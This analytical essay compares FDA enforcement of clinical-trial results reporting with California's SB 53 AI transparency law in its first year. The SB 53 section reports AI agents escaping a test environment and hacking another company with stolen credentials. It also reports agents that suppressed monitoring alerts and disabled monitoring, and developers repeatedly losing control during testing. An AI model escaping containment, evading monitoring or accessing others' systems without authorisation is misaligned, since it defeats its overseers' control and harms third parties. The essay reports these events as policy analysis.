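Whether reminders are enough depends on why sponsors fail to report. Marty Makary, who announced the emails when he was FDA commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold, who advise sponsors, say that in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. In some cases the original sponsor no longer exists. Two other lawyers said that researchers tend to think about publishing in a journal and may not know about the registry (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*).

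The response to Pre-Notices supports this explanation, although lawyers for sponsors would also prefer it. A company determined to hide a result would be unlikely to publish it within 22 days of a letter that carries no penalty. Universities also report less often than companies, even though they have less to gain from concealment. Still, a few sponsors could do a lot of harm by hiding results if their trials are the ones that went badly. Acceleron's study was negative, and the company submitted the results only when the FDA publicly threatened fines.

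### The petition for fines

In February 2023, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a nonprofit that campaigns for access to medicines, formally petitioned the FDA to enforce the law more strictly. The FDA (2024) replied a year later.

| Request | The FDA's answer |
|---|---|
| Send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year until compliance improves | Refused; it must weigh this work against its other programmes |
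| Issue Notices more readily when sponsors ignore a Pre-Notice | Refused; sponsors that are working on their results should have time to finish |
| Fine sponsors that ignore a Notice | Refused; the decision is at the agency's discretion |
| Replace the guidance on fines and set new priorities | Refused, but it will consider UAEM's priorities if it revises the guidance |
| Publish the Pre-Notices | Granted; it posted them all in December 2023 and planned quarterly updates |

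UAEM was asking for more Pre-Notices every year than the FDA had sent in its history. The FDA objected that no software can reliably identify which trials the law covers. Its staff have to read confidential files on each trial before they send a letter, which takes time away from work such as reviewing inspections of clinical trials. The objection is fair, and the difficulty comes from the complicated definition of an applicable clinical trial. A law that covered every trial would be much easier to enforce.

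The FDA objected to fines mainly because of the procedure involved. It would have to gather evidence, choose witnesses and prove the violation at a hearing before an administrative law judge. The sponsor could then appeal to a board within the health department, and after that to a federal court. But the FDA has already decided that a sponsor broke the law by the time it issues a Notice, and missing results are easy to prove because the registry entry has none. Only a few sponsors have received a Notice, so the agency would not need to bring many cases.

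The FDA also argued that its approach works, because sponsors had resolved all five Notices it had issued by December 2023. It added that more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found few violations of the registry rules. The Notices show that sponsors comply once the FDA pursues them, but they are weak evidence about the thousands of sponsors it has not contacted. The inspection findings are hard to reconcile with the FDA's later estimate that 29.6% of trials lack results, though the inspected sponsors may be more careful than most.

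Fines are supposed to influence even sponsors that never receive a letter. The FDA sends 35 Pre-Notices a year and 3,000 trials are overdue, so the chance of receiving one in a given year is about 1%, and the letter carries no fine. A few fines would make ignoring the deadline riskier. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania told the New York Times that the FDA should "just drop the hammer on this". Christopher Morten, a lawyer who worked on the petition, worried that the reminders would be "more symbolic than substantive". Bruckner is more optimistic and expects the reminders to leave FDA staff with far fewer trials to check by hand. These views are compatible, because the FDA could email reminders to everyone, send Pre-Notices to those who do not respond, and fine the few who ignore a Notice.

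UAEM and the FDA also disagreed about which trials should come first. UAEM wanted to start with NIH-funded trials of approved products, especially widely used ones, because patients are taking them now. The FDA gives priority to unapproved products, partly because doctors can already read an approved product's label and the agency's review of it. It also gives priority to sponsors that often break the rules. The FDA is right that a failed trial of an abandoned drug may have no other public record. But an approved drug's label may omit a later trial in which the drug failed to treat another disease, and doctors may be prescribing it for that disease.

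The agency does not seem to have followed its priorities closely. Curtin and colleagues judged that most of the cases they studied broadly fitted its approach, but only 22% of the Pre-Notices and one of the Notices concerned trials that closely matched its criteria. One Notice was about a treatment for rosacea, a skin condition. Deciding what counts as a close match takes judgement, and Curtin and her five co-authors are all affiliated with UAEM.

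In a separate white paper, UAEM complained that Pre-Notices do not consistently state when penalties might follow. In its 2026 letter to Duchesnay, the FDA said it would look at the trial again after 30 days but gave no date for a Notice. The Notice came about seven months after the letter.

### Withholding federal grants

The government can also withhold money from universities and hospitals that run trials with public funding. The 2007 law requires NIH and other federal funders to confirm that a grantee has reported its applicable trials before they release more funds, and gives the grantee 30 days to correct an omission. For trials that the law does not cover, NIH can make reporting a condition of the grant. Only the funder can enforce that condition, because the FDA has no power over those trials.

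Withholding grant money should threaten a university more than a fine that the FDA has never imposed. But it could also stop research by people who had nothing to do with the overdue trial, which may make NIH reluctant to do it. Many NIH-funded trials have missed the reporting deadline, but there seems to be no public count of the grants that NIH has withheld as a result.

Federal agencies, including NIH, also run trials, but Craven reports that none of the Pre-Notices in Ramachandran's collection went to one. The FDA told UAEM that it works with NIH on grantees' overdue trials and was looking for ways to improve their compliance. It was also considering writing to the heads of institutions with several overdue trials, which might help when the researcher has left or does not know the rules.

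## Public trackers of unreported trials

The FDA does not publish a list of overdue trials, but outsiders can compile one from the public registry. Ben Goldacre, who led the Oxford project on switched outcomes, devised a website that does this. The FDAAA TrialsTracker, named after the initials of the 2007 law, opened in February 2018. RAPS (2018) reported that campaigners released an open letter with the launch, complaining that the FDA had not issued any fines. Kwon's *New Automated Tool Monitors Clinical Trial Reporting* describes an earlier version, from 2016, that covered every trial on ClinicalTrials.gov. The 2018 version follows only trials that seem to fall under the law, so a sponsor on the list cannot easily reply that reporting was optional.

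### From registry entry to overdue list

As of late 2026, the tracker's software downloads the registry about once a week and runs a series of checks on each trial. The table follows an example trial from *Why is this trial due to report?* (2018) by the Bennett Institute, the Oxford research group that runs the site. The trial compared two drug combinations for pain during labour.

| Check | Registry entry | Outcome |
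|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2014 | The test for trials that began before the Final Rule applies |
| Final primary measurement | 19 January 2017 | One day after the rule took effect, so the rule covers it |
| Type of study | Phase 4 trial of drugs as treatment | Covered |
| Location | At least one US site | Covered |
| "FDA-regulated" field | "Yes" or blank | Not excluded |
| Results | None posted or under review | Unreported |
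| Certificate of delay | None | No later deadline |
| Date of the check | 22 February 2018 | More than a year and 30 days have passed, so the trial is overdue |

The site lists each overdue trial with its sponsor's name, ranks the sponsors, and shows how much the FDA could have fined them. It calculates the potential fines by adding $11,569 for every day after the first year and 30 days. If the blood-pressure company were 100 days past that point, the site would show about $1.2 million. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre put the total potential fines for all sponsors at over $4 billion by September 2019.

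That total assumes the FDA sent every sponsor a notice the day after the deadline and every sponsor ignored it. In practice, most sponsors report within weeks of a first letter, so the government would have collected far less. The total is more useful as a measure of how long results have been missing than as an estimate of lost revenue.

The tracker showed 21.5% of results missing in spring 2026, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), down from about 39% in March 2019. Both figures count late results as reported, so they do not show how many sponsors met the deadline.

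### Errors in the list

The registry's managers know which trials the law covers but do not publish that information, according to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*. The Oxford team therefore has to infer it, and would rather miss an overdue trial than wrongly accuse a sponsor. For example, it assumes that every certificate of delay lasts the full two years, because the registry does not show which kind the sponsor has.

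For trials that began before the Final Rule, the team at first counted only those with a listed US site, because the registry keeps confidential whether a sponsor had applied to the FDA to test the drug. This method missed trials that listed no location. In March 2019 the team began using the newer "FDA-regulated" field for older trials whose sponsors had filled it in, as the Bennett Institute's *FDAAA TrialsTracker* (2019) describes. The number of trials due to report results rose from 2,639 to 2,726, and the share reported barely changed.

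The tracker has also listed trials wrongly. One sponsor objected that its trial involved only over-the-counter medicines, which it said the FDA did not regulate for this purpose. The Bennett Institute's *Making the FDAAA TrialsTracker even better than current ClinicalTrials.gov data* (2018) explains that the tracker's team asked the sponsor to state this in the registry, and the trial left the list at the next update. A sponsor could escape the list by falsely changing one field, but it would be putting a false legal statement on the public record.

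Older attempts to identify covered trials show how large such errors can be. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) identified 13,327 trials that were "highly likely" to fall under the law. After reviewing a sample, the researchers judged that 45% of the industry-funded trials did not have to report results, compared with 6% of those with NIH funding. Ranking sponsors from that list would have been much too harsh on companies. The fields that NIH added in 2017 should have made these mistakes less common.

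### What the first audits found

The Oxford team published a study of each registry. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito et al., 2018) examined the older EU registry, where nearly all drug trials since 2004 had to report results. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined the US registry. The US figures by type of sponsor come from Medical Xpress (2020).

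| | EU, January 2018 | US, September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials due | 7,274 | 4,209 |
| Reported at any time | 49.5% | 63.8% |
| Reported within a year | – | 40.9% |
| Companies | 68.1% at any time | 50% within a year |
| Universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors | 11.0% at any time | 34% within a year |
| US government | – | 31% within a year |

Companies did better at reporting in both places, and so did sponsors with many trials. In the United States, however, an overdue company trial was more likely than an overdue university trial to stay unreported. Perhaps companies report routine trials on time, so their overdue trials more often involve failed products, defunct firms or results that somebody would prefer to hide. The study cannot separate these explanations.

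Neither study assessed the quality of the results. In the American study, DeVito and colleagues counted a trial as reported even if the library was still reviewing the submission.

### Whether naming sponsors changes behaviour

The share of American trials reported on time did not improve between July 2018 and September 2019, although the tracker listed every late sponsor. Reporting in Europe rose considerably after the team opened a similar tracker there in 2018. By May 2021, sponsors had reported results for 70.2% of the trials that were due on the older EU registry.

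Dal-Ré, Goldacre and colleagues (2022), in *European non-commercial sponsors showed substantial variation in results reporting*, followed 49 universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors with at least 50 registered trials each. These sponsors had reported results for 147 of 983 due trials (15%) in January 2018 and 1,332 of 2,134 (62%) in May 2021. The number of sponsors that had reported no results fell from 27 to 10.

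The backlog shrank much less than these percentages suggest. The 49 sponsors were missing 836 results in 2018 and 802 in 2021. The 14 British sponsors cut their total from 145 to 46, but the total for the other 35 rose from 691 to 756. This comparison slightly understates the sponsors' progress, because a trial counts as due only if its entry shows that it has ended. Sponsors that corrected old entries would therefore have added to their backlog.

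Dal-Ré and colleagues also compared the five non-commercial sponsors with the most trials with results due in each of ten European countries. They found very large differences in reporting between countries in May 2021, which suggests that a public ranking is not enough by itself. The last column gives the share of all these sponsors' registered trials whose entries were too incomplete or contradictory to show whether results were due.

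| Country | Trials due | Reported | Unclear entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 495 | 94% | 3% |
| Belgium | 140 | 69% | 15% |
| Germany | 230 | 58% | 14% |
| Denmark | 300 | 40% | 14% |
| Austria | 324 | 40% | 9% |
| Sweden | 69 | 35% | 12% |
| Italy | 50 | 34% | 49% |
| Netherlands | 91 | 21% | 15% |
| Spain | 39 | 10% | 29% |
| France | 78 | 4% | 12% |

British sponsors faced other pressure besides the ranking. A House of Commons committee took up unreported trials in 2018, and campaigners published a report on British universities that November. TranspariMED's *Missing clinical trial data in Europe* (2021) credits the rise in British reporting to the parliamentary inquiry and the national regulator's follow-up. Britain's large non-commercial sponsors also started from a higher reporting rate. In January 2018, before the EU tracker existed, they had reported 42% of due trials,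 compared with 6% for the others in the group of 49.

Letters from regulators are another possible explanation. By autumn 2022, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, regulators in six EU countries were contacting sponsors about missing results. In Belgium, sponsors then uploaded results for 45% of the 577 trials on the previous year's list. In Denmark, where the regulator stepped up its talks with sponsors, about 230 of some 300 missing results appeared. The regulators in France, Italy and Spain did not answer TranspariMED's questions about their work. Some of this work probably came too late to affect the May 2021 figures. The regulators also used lists from EMA, so they did not need the Oxford tracker.

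The tracker may still have helped by giving politicians and campaigners something to cite. Dal-Ré and colleagues think that Parliament's interest after the tracker's launch prompted British universities to respond. Two of these four researchers built the tracker, so they are not neutral, but the timing is consistent with their explanation. German universities' compliance also improved after campaigners publicised their 7% rate in late 2019.

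Reporting also improved at US universities after the campaign group UAEM ranked them in 2019 and contacted them about their missing results. By 2021, the share of unreported trials had fallen from 30% to 7%, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Has Long Way to Go to Correct Trial Reporting Noncompliance*. The number of trials had more than tripled to 1,516, so the number of missing results fell only from at most about 150 to about 106. Universities seem to have got much better at reporting new trials but made less progress on old ones. UAEM was measuring the effect of its own campaign and had no comparison group.

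Public naming therefore seems to work mainly when someone the sponsor cannot ignore acts on the list. The Greater Paris University Hospitals had reported results for one of 31 due trials by May 2021, after almost three years on the EU tracker. According to Prescrire, they have since promised to report all the trials they fund by 2028, in response to recommendations from French ministries.

### What outside tracking depends on

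The Oxford team could build its trackers because the registries provided a public list of trials that had started, a due date for each result, machine-readable records, and a named party responsible for each trial. The older EU registry provided none of these reliably.

The registry's list of trials was incomplete. A results record names every country where a trial took place, and the registry should also contain a protocol for each country. TranspariMED's 2021 report compared the two and found only 49% of the expected protocols for France, with at least 1,207 missing. This check works only for trials with results. A trial with neither a protocol nor results would not appear in the registry at all, and an AI developer's unreported test would also leave no record.

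Goldacre and colleagues found 11,531 trials marked as finished in every country, but had to exclude 3,392 (29%) of them because they had no completion date. Among otherwise eligible trials, 90% of those with a date were due to report results, while only 22% of those without one had reported them. If 90% of the undated trials were also due, the overall reporting rate would have been about 42%, not 49.5%.

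Other entries were inconsistent. Of the 5,754 trials marked as finished in only some of their countries, 4,846 had an end date for the whole trial, which should appear only once every country has finished. A university could therefore stay off the overdue list by leaving a field blank or failing to update it. US law deals with this better because the deadline runs from the originally expected date of the final primary measurement if the sponsor never enters the actual date, and the sponsor is legally responsible for keeping the entry accurate.

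TranspariMED compared countries without using completion dates. It took all single-country trials that regulators had approved by 2015 and counted how many had results by December 2020. The rate was 64% in the UK, 44% in Germany, 17% in France and Italy, and 10% in the Netherlands. These figures include company trials and a few that were still running, so they are more useful for comparing countries than as compliance rates. TranspariMED also estimated that 14 countries were missing at least 5,976 results, but it used the UK rate as its benchmark, so the UK's total was automatically zero.

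Responsibility was also harder to assign in Europe. Each American trial has a single lead sponsor who must report it. On the EU registry, sponsors typed their names as free text, so one company could appear as both "GSK Ltd" and "GlaxoSmithKline Limited", and the Oxford team had to merge these by hand. When a finished trial was still marked as ongoing, the sponsor might have failed to tell the national regulator, or the regulator might have failed to update the entry.

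The newer EU registry, CTIS, has better registration data, but software cannot easily detect whether an uploaded document contains results. The Polish dashboard for CTIS breaks down reporting by sponsor, according to Bruckner. However, outsiders cannot be sure which results are late without data on deadline extensions.

Even with good data, a tracker's software needs maintenance. The Bennett Institute's *The FDAAA TrialsTracker is Back Online!* (2025) explains that the US tracker went without updates from February 2024 to March 2025 because its grant had run out, parts of the code were out of date, and a redesign of ClinicalTrials.gov had broken the program that looked for results under review. The team eventually repaired it between funded projects. DeVito and colleagues had pointed out that a fraction of the fines the FDA could have collected would pay for this kind of audit.

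## California's SB 53 in its first year

The trial trackers depend on public registries that list trials and show when their results are due. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, created no similar registry for AI models. Each developer publishes its reports on its own website, and what it has to report depends largely on a policy it writes itself.

### What a developer must publish

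The law, whose text AGORA reproduces, sets lighter duties for smaller companies. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so the law would cover a developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

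Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report is more like a product label than a safety assessment. It lists the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add four summaries, which the table pairs with invented entries that might meet the requirement.

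| Required summary | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Assessments of catastrophic risk under the developer's framework | "We assessed Model X for weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks" |
| Results of those assessments | "We judged all three risks to be low" |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | "An outside group tested the model for three days" |
| Other steps taken under the framework | "Our safety committee reviewed the findings before release" |

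These entries contain no scores and name no tests. A court might find them too thin to count as summaries, but the law sets no format, length or level of detail. It encourages developers to follow industry best practice but does not require it. Such a report would earn almost no points under STREAM, the proposed standard for reporting benchmarks.

Lawmakers knew when they voted that SB 53 made reporting mandatory but did little to standardise it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from two days before the end of the session, states that the bill prescribes no particular standards for disclosure. It also warns that system cards vary so widely in depth that some models can seem safer than others when they are not. Yet in the law's opening findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

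A large developer must also publish a "frontier AI framework", its general policy for managing catastrophic risk. It must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the response to incidents. The developer decides the content of the policy but must follow it. The developer may change the framework but must publish the new version, and a justification for any material change, within 30 days.

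SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

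### What lawmakers cut from the bill

The committee lists the concessions the bill's supporters made to opponents, mainly business groups. An earlier California Assembly analysis describes another provision, on capability thresholds, that was not kept in that form.

| Subject | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
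| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Safety incidents | Broader definition | Some types count only if they cause harm |
| False or misleading statements | Banned | Banned unless made reasonably and in good faith |
| Capability thresholds | In each transparency report, which had to disclose whether the model exceeded them | In the framework; the report summarises results |

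The provision in the last row is the closest that any version of the bill came to requiring a data element. It would have let readers check each report for the threshold and for a statement of whether the model had crossed it. Some developers provide this information anyway, as Anthropic did for its biological-weapons thresholds, but under the final law readers can insist on it only if the developer has promised it in its own framework.

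### Redactions, false statements and fines

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Clinical trial sponsors may redact a protocol for fewer reasons, and they may not redact anything that the results record requires elsewhere. SB 53 doesn't list information that must stay unredacted, so a developer could in principle redact a test score. It would have to disclose the redaction, and a regulator could later ask to see the score.

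The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, and bars large developers from misleading the public about their compliance with their frameworks. It exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless mistake would still break the law. For example, if a developer wrote that outside experts had found no dangerous capabilities when one of the five had found some, good faith alone would not be a defence.

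SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements is harder to apply to a judgement such as "the risk is low" than to a statement of fact. Experts disagree about these risks, so a developer could usually find a reasonable basis for its view. A misleading choice of evidence might still break the law, but someone would first have to discover what the developer left out.

Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be liable. The penalty does not grow by the day, whereas under the rates in the 2007 law, a trial sponsor that ignored a Notice of Noncompliance could owe $1 million after about 100 days, though the FDA has apparently never fined one. The penalty clause does not mention frontier developers below the revenue threshold, although they must also publish reports and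 avoid false statements.

### The July 2026 incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face.

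The agents ran on experimental models. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model to others, so OpenAI did not have to publish any risk assessment of these models before testing them. The law separately requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake. The attack fell outside the law's definition of an incident.

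| Type of critical safety incident | How the Hugging Face attack compares |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed | No reported injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No reported harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed | Loss of control, but no reported injuries |
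| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The closest match, if the agents deceived OpenAI and did not merely break out |

The fourth type also excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke. A lawyer could argue that the attack qualified, since agents that hack another company unsupervised are among the dangers the law was written to address. The argument would depend on whether the agents actively deceived OpenAI, which is an odd test for a reporting duty. A simpler rule would cover any case where a model accesses someone else's computers without authorisation.

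Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report the attack, the public might not have learned of it from the report, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Large developers also send the same office summaries of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, and these are exempt too. The legislature reasoned that releasing such reports could endanger public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to temporarily withhold details of an unpatched flaw, but a weaker one for permanently withholding the fact that an incident occurred.

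The confidentiality matters because much of the danger may arise before release. Boone notes that in October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. According to the complaint, it also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody outside the company and the state can tell whether its confidential summaries mentioned any of this. The nearest equivalent in the trial system is a phase 1 trial, which sponsors do not have to report publicly. Unlike a phase 1 trial, however, an AI system being tested could break into another organization's computers.

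### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that has just had a public failure benefits from supporting regulation, particularly if the new rules would also bind its competitors. The request still helped lawmakers because it made it harder for the industry to argue that the existing law was too strict.

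Apparently, no amendment had followed by mid-November. Governor Gavin Newsom instead issued an executive order on 18 September. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a LessWrong post, that the order directed state agencies to develop recommendations on compulsory independent verification, auditors stationed inside AI companies, emergency shutdown mechanisms, and wider incident reporting. The recommendations were due on 16 November but were not yet public when Moses wrote.

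Two of these ideas have been proposed before. Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill, also by Wiener, that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to pay for annual outside audits. Lawmakers then dropped audits from SB 53. Two newer California laws address AI auditing, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. One creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and the other will require anyone who audits AI systems to join a registry from 2029. Moses adds that a new California law usually takes effect the following January, so a change to the reporting duty could take a year or more unless two-thirds of legislators agree to speed it up.

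### The first alleged violation: GPT-5.3-Codex

Without audits, outsiders have done the checking. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Less than three months later, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation of a violation. The group compares what a company promised in its framework with what the company's system card shows it did, a method similar to the Oxford team's checks on medical journals.

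The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model, to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said the company did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

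OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

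OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said its tests and its experts' judgement showed that the model did not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and was relying on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

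OpenAI's reply about autonomy is the weaker of its two. If a company cannot measure a capability reliably, a cautious reading of its own policy would assume that the capability might be present. The reply about wording is harder to judge, but the timing does not help OpenAI. The company explained its reading in the document that accompanied the release, much as a trial sponsor might explain in the final article what the protocol had meant. If OpenAI had revised the framework a month earlier, there might have been no dispute.

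The good-faith exception would probably not help OpenAI either, because it applies to false or misleading statements and not to the duty to follow the framework. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would still be in violation, though its sincere belief in its own reading might reduce the fine.

### The second: missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company committed in the framework to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards.

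OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, none of the system cards gives a tier for any of the four dangers, which leaves 12 missing entries. The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, because the card for GPT-6 Astra gives a rating of "critical" under the older policy, and a reader learns at least as much from that rating as from a tier number.

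The answer is much less convincing for loss of control. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk, so no older rating can replace the missing tier. OpenAI did publish alignment tests in its card for GPT-6 Astra, and it could argue that they assess the same risk. But test results do not show which tier the company thinks the model belongs in, or which safeguards should follow. The gap is also awkward because OpenAI released two of the three models in or after July, when it disclosed that its agents had escaped.

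OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. If so, it followed its framework, but the law also requires it to summarise the results of assessments made under the framework, and it is hard to see how a summary could leave out the tier. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it broke its own policy. Its best remaining defence is that the older ratings are the assessments the new framework refers to. That would cover two or three of the dangers at most.

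SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. The maximum fine is $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier counts separately.

### What the Attorney General has done

Only California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can seek these fines. After the first allegation, his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not seem to have announced a case over either of the Midas Project's complaints.

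The California Attorney General's Office acted on the Hugging Face attack instead, and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reports that Bonta said publicly that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

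Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes, and misled the public about its precautions. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the alleged practices. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson said that since July OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

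The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides only for fines, while a nuisance claim lets a judge order a company to change its behaviour. SB 53 could still come into the case, because the unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. But the state's most important action against an AI developer in SB 53's first year began with an attack that another company noticed, rather than with a defective risk-assessment summary.

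The lawsuit also shows how hard it is to verify a developer's account afterwards. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. Readers are unlikely to get a full list of incidents from a system card if investigators cannot get one by subpoena.

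### Checking a summary and checking a trial record

The trial rules and SB 53 differ in ways that affect how much an outsider can check.

| | US trial results | SB 53 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the content | Congress and NIH, field by field | The developer, mostly through its own framework |
| Whether an omission is visible | Usually, because the registration lists the planned outcomes | Only if the framework made a specific promise |
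| Who may act | The FDA can seek fines; federal funders can withhold grants | The Attorney General alone can seek fines |
| What outsiders can track | Missing results across thousands of trials | Whether each released model has a report, and whether it matches that developer's framework |

The Midas Project could find the missing tiers only because OpenAI had named four dangers and promised a tier for each. The framework was, in effect, the equivalent of a trial protocol. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider relevant risks", the Midas Project would have had no grounds to object to the same system cards. SB 53 therefore rewards vague frameworks, since a developer that makes precise promises takes on a legal risk that vaguer competitors avoid. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low minimum standard, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan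 of your choice". Trial sponsors can also gain from vagueness, but NIH at least requires every sponsor to name a measure and a time point.

Outsiders can spot a missing report sooner under SB 53 than under trial reporting mandates. A model's release is public, so anyone can check that day whether a report exists, whereas outsiders normally have to wait a year after a trial's final measurement. SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These employees may know about a test that the summary left out, which outsiders could not discover by comparing public documents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, so the protection does not cover them.

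There are few enough models that people could maintain a public tracker of AI summaries by hand. The table for OpenAI would have three rows, one for each release since May, and four columns for the promised tiers. Anthropic uses different thresholds, so its table would need different columns, and nobody could rank the companies as the Oxford team ranks trial sponsors. The law also has no equivalent of the trial registry's archive. Developers do not have to keep old versions of their frameworks online, so a watchdog has to save its own copies to prove that a promise has changed.

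### Choices the state has yet to make

The Carnegie Endowment's report of November 2026, which Ziosi wrote with Scott Singer and eleven others, makes the best case for starting with such a flexible law. AI changes quickly, so detailed rules could become outdated, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence, and by that standard its first year was a partial success. OpenAI's framework and system cards gave the Midas Project enough detail to make a specific, checkable complaint, which would have had no legal force a year earlier. But the evidence about the escaped agents came from the companies involved and from an investigation, not from reports the law required.

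The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but the law gives it no explicit power to demand the underlying test data or run its own tests, so the Carnegie team's description of the law as "trust but verify" overstates the verification. The team itself says that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One member of the team, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the governor's working group on AI and now works at Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

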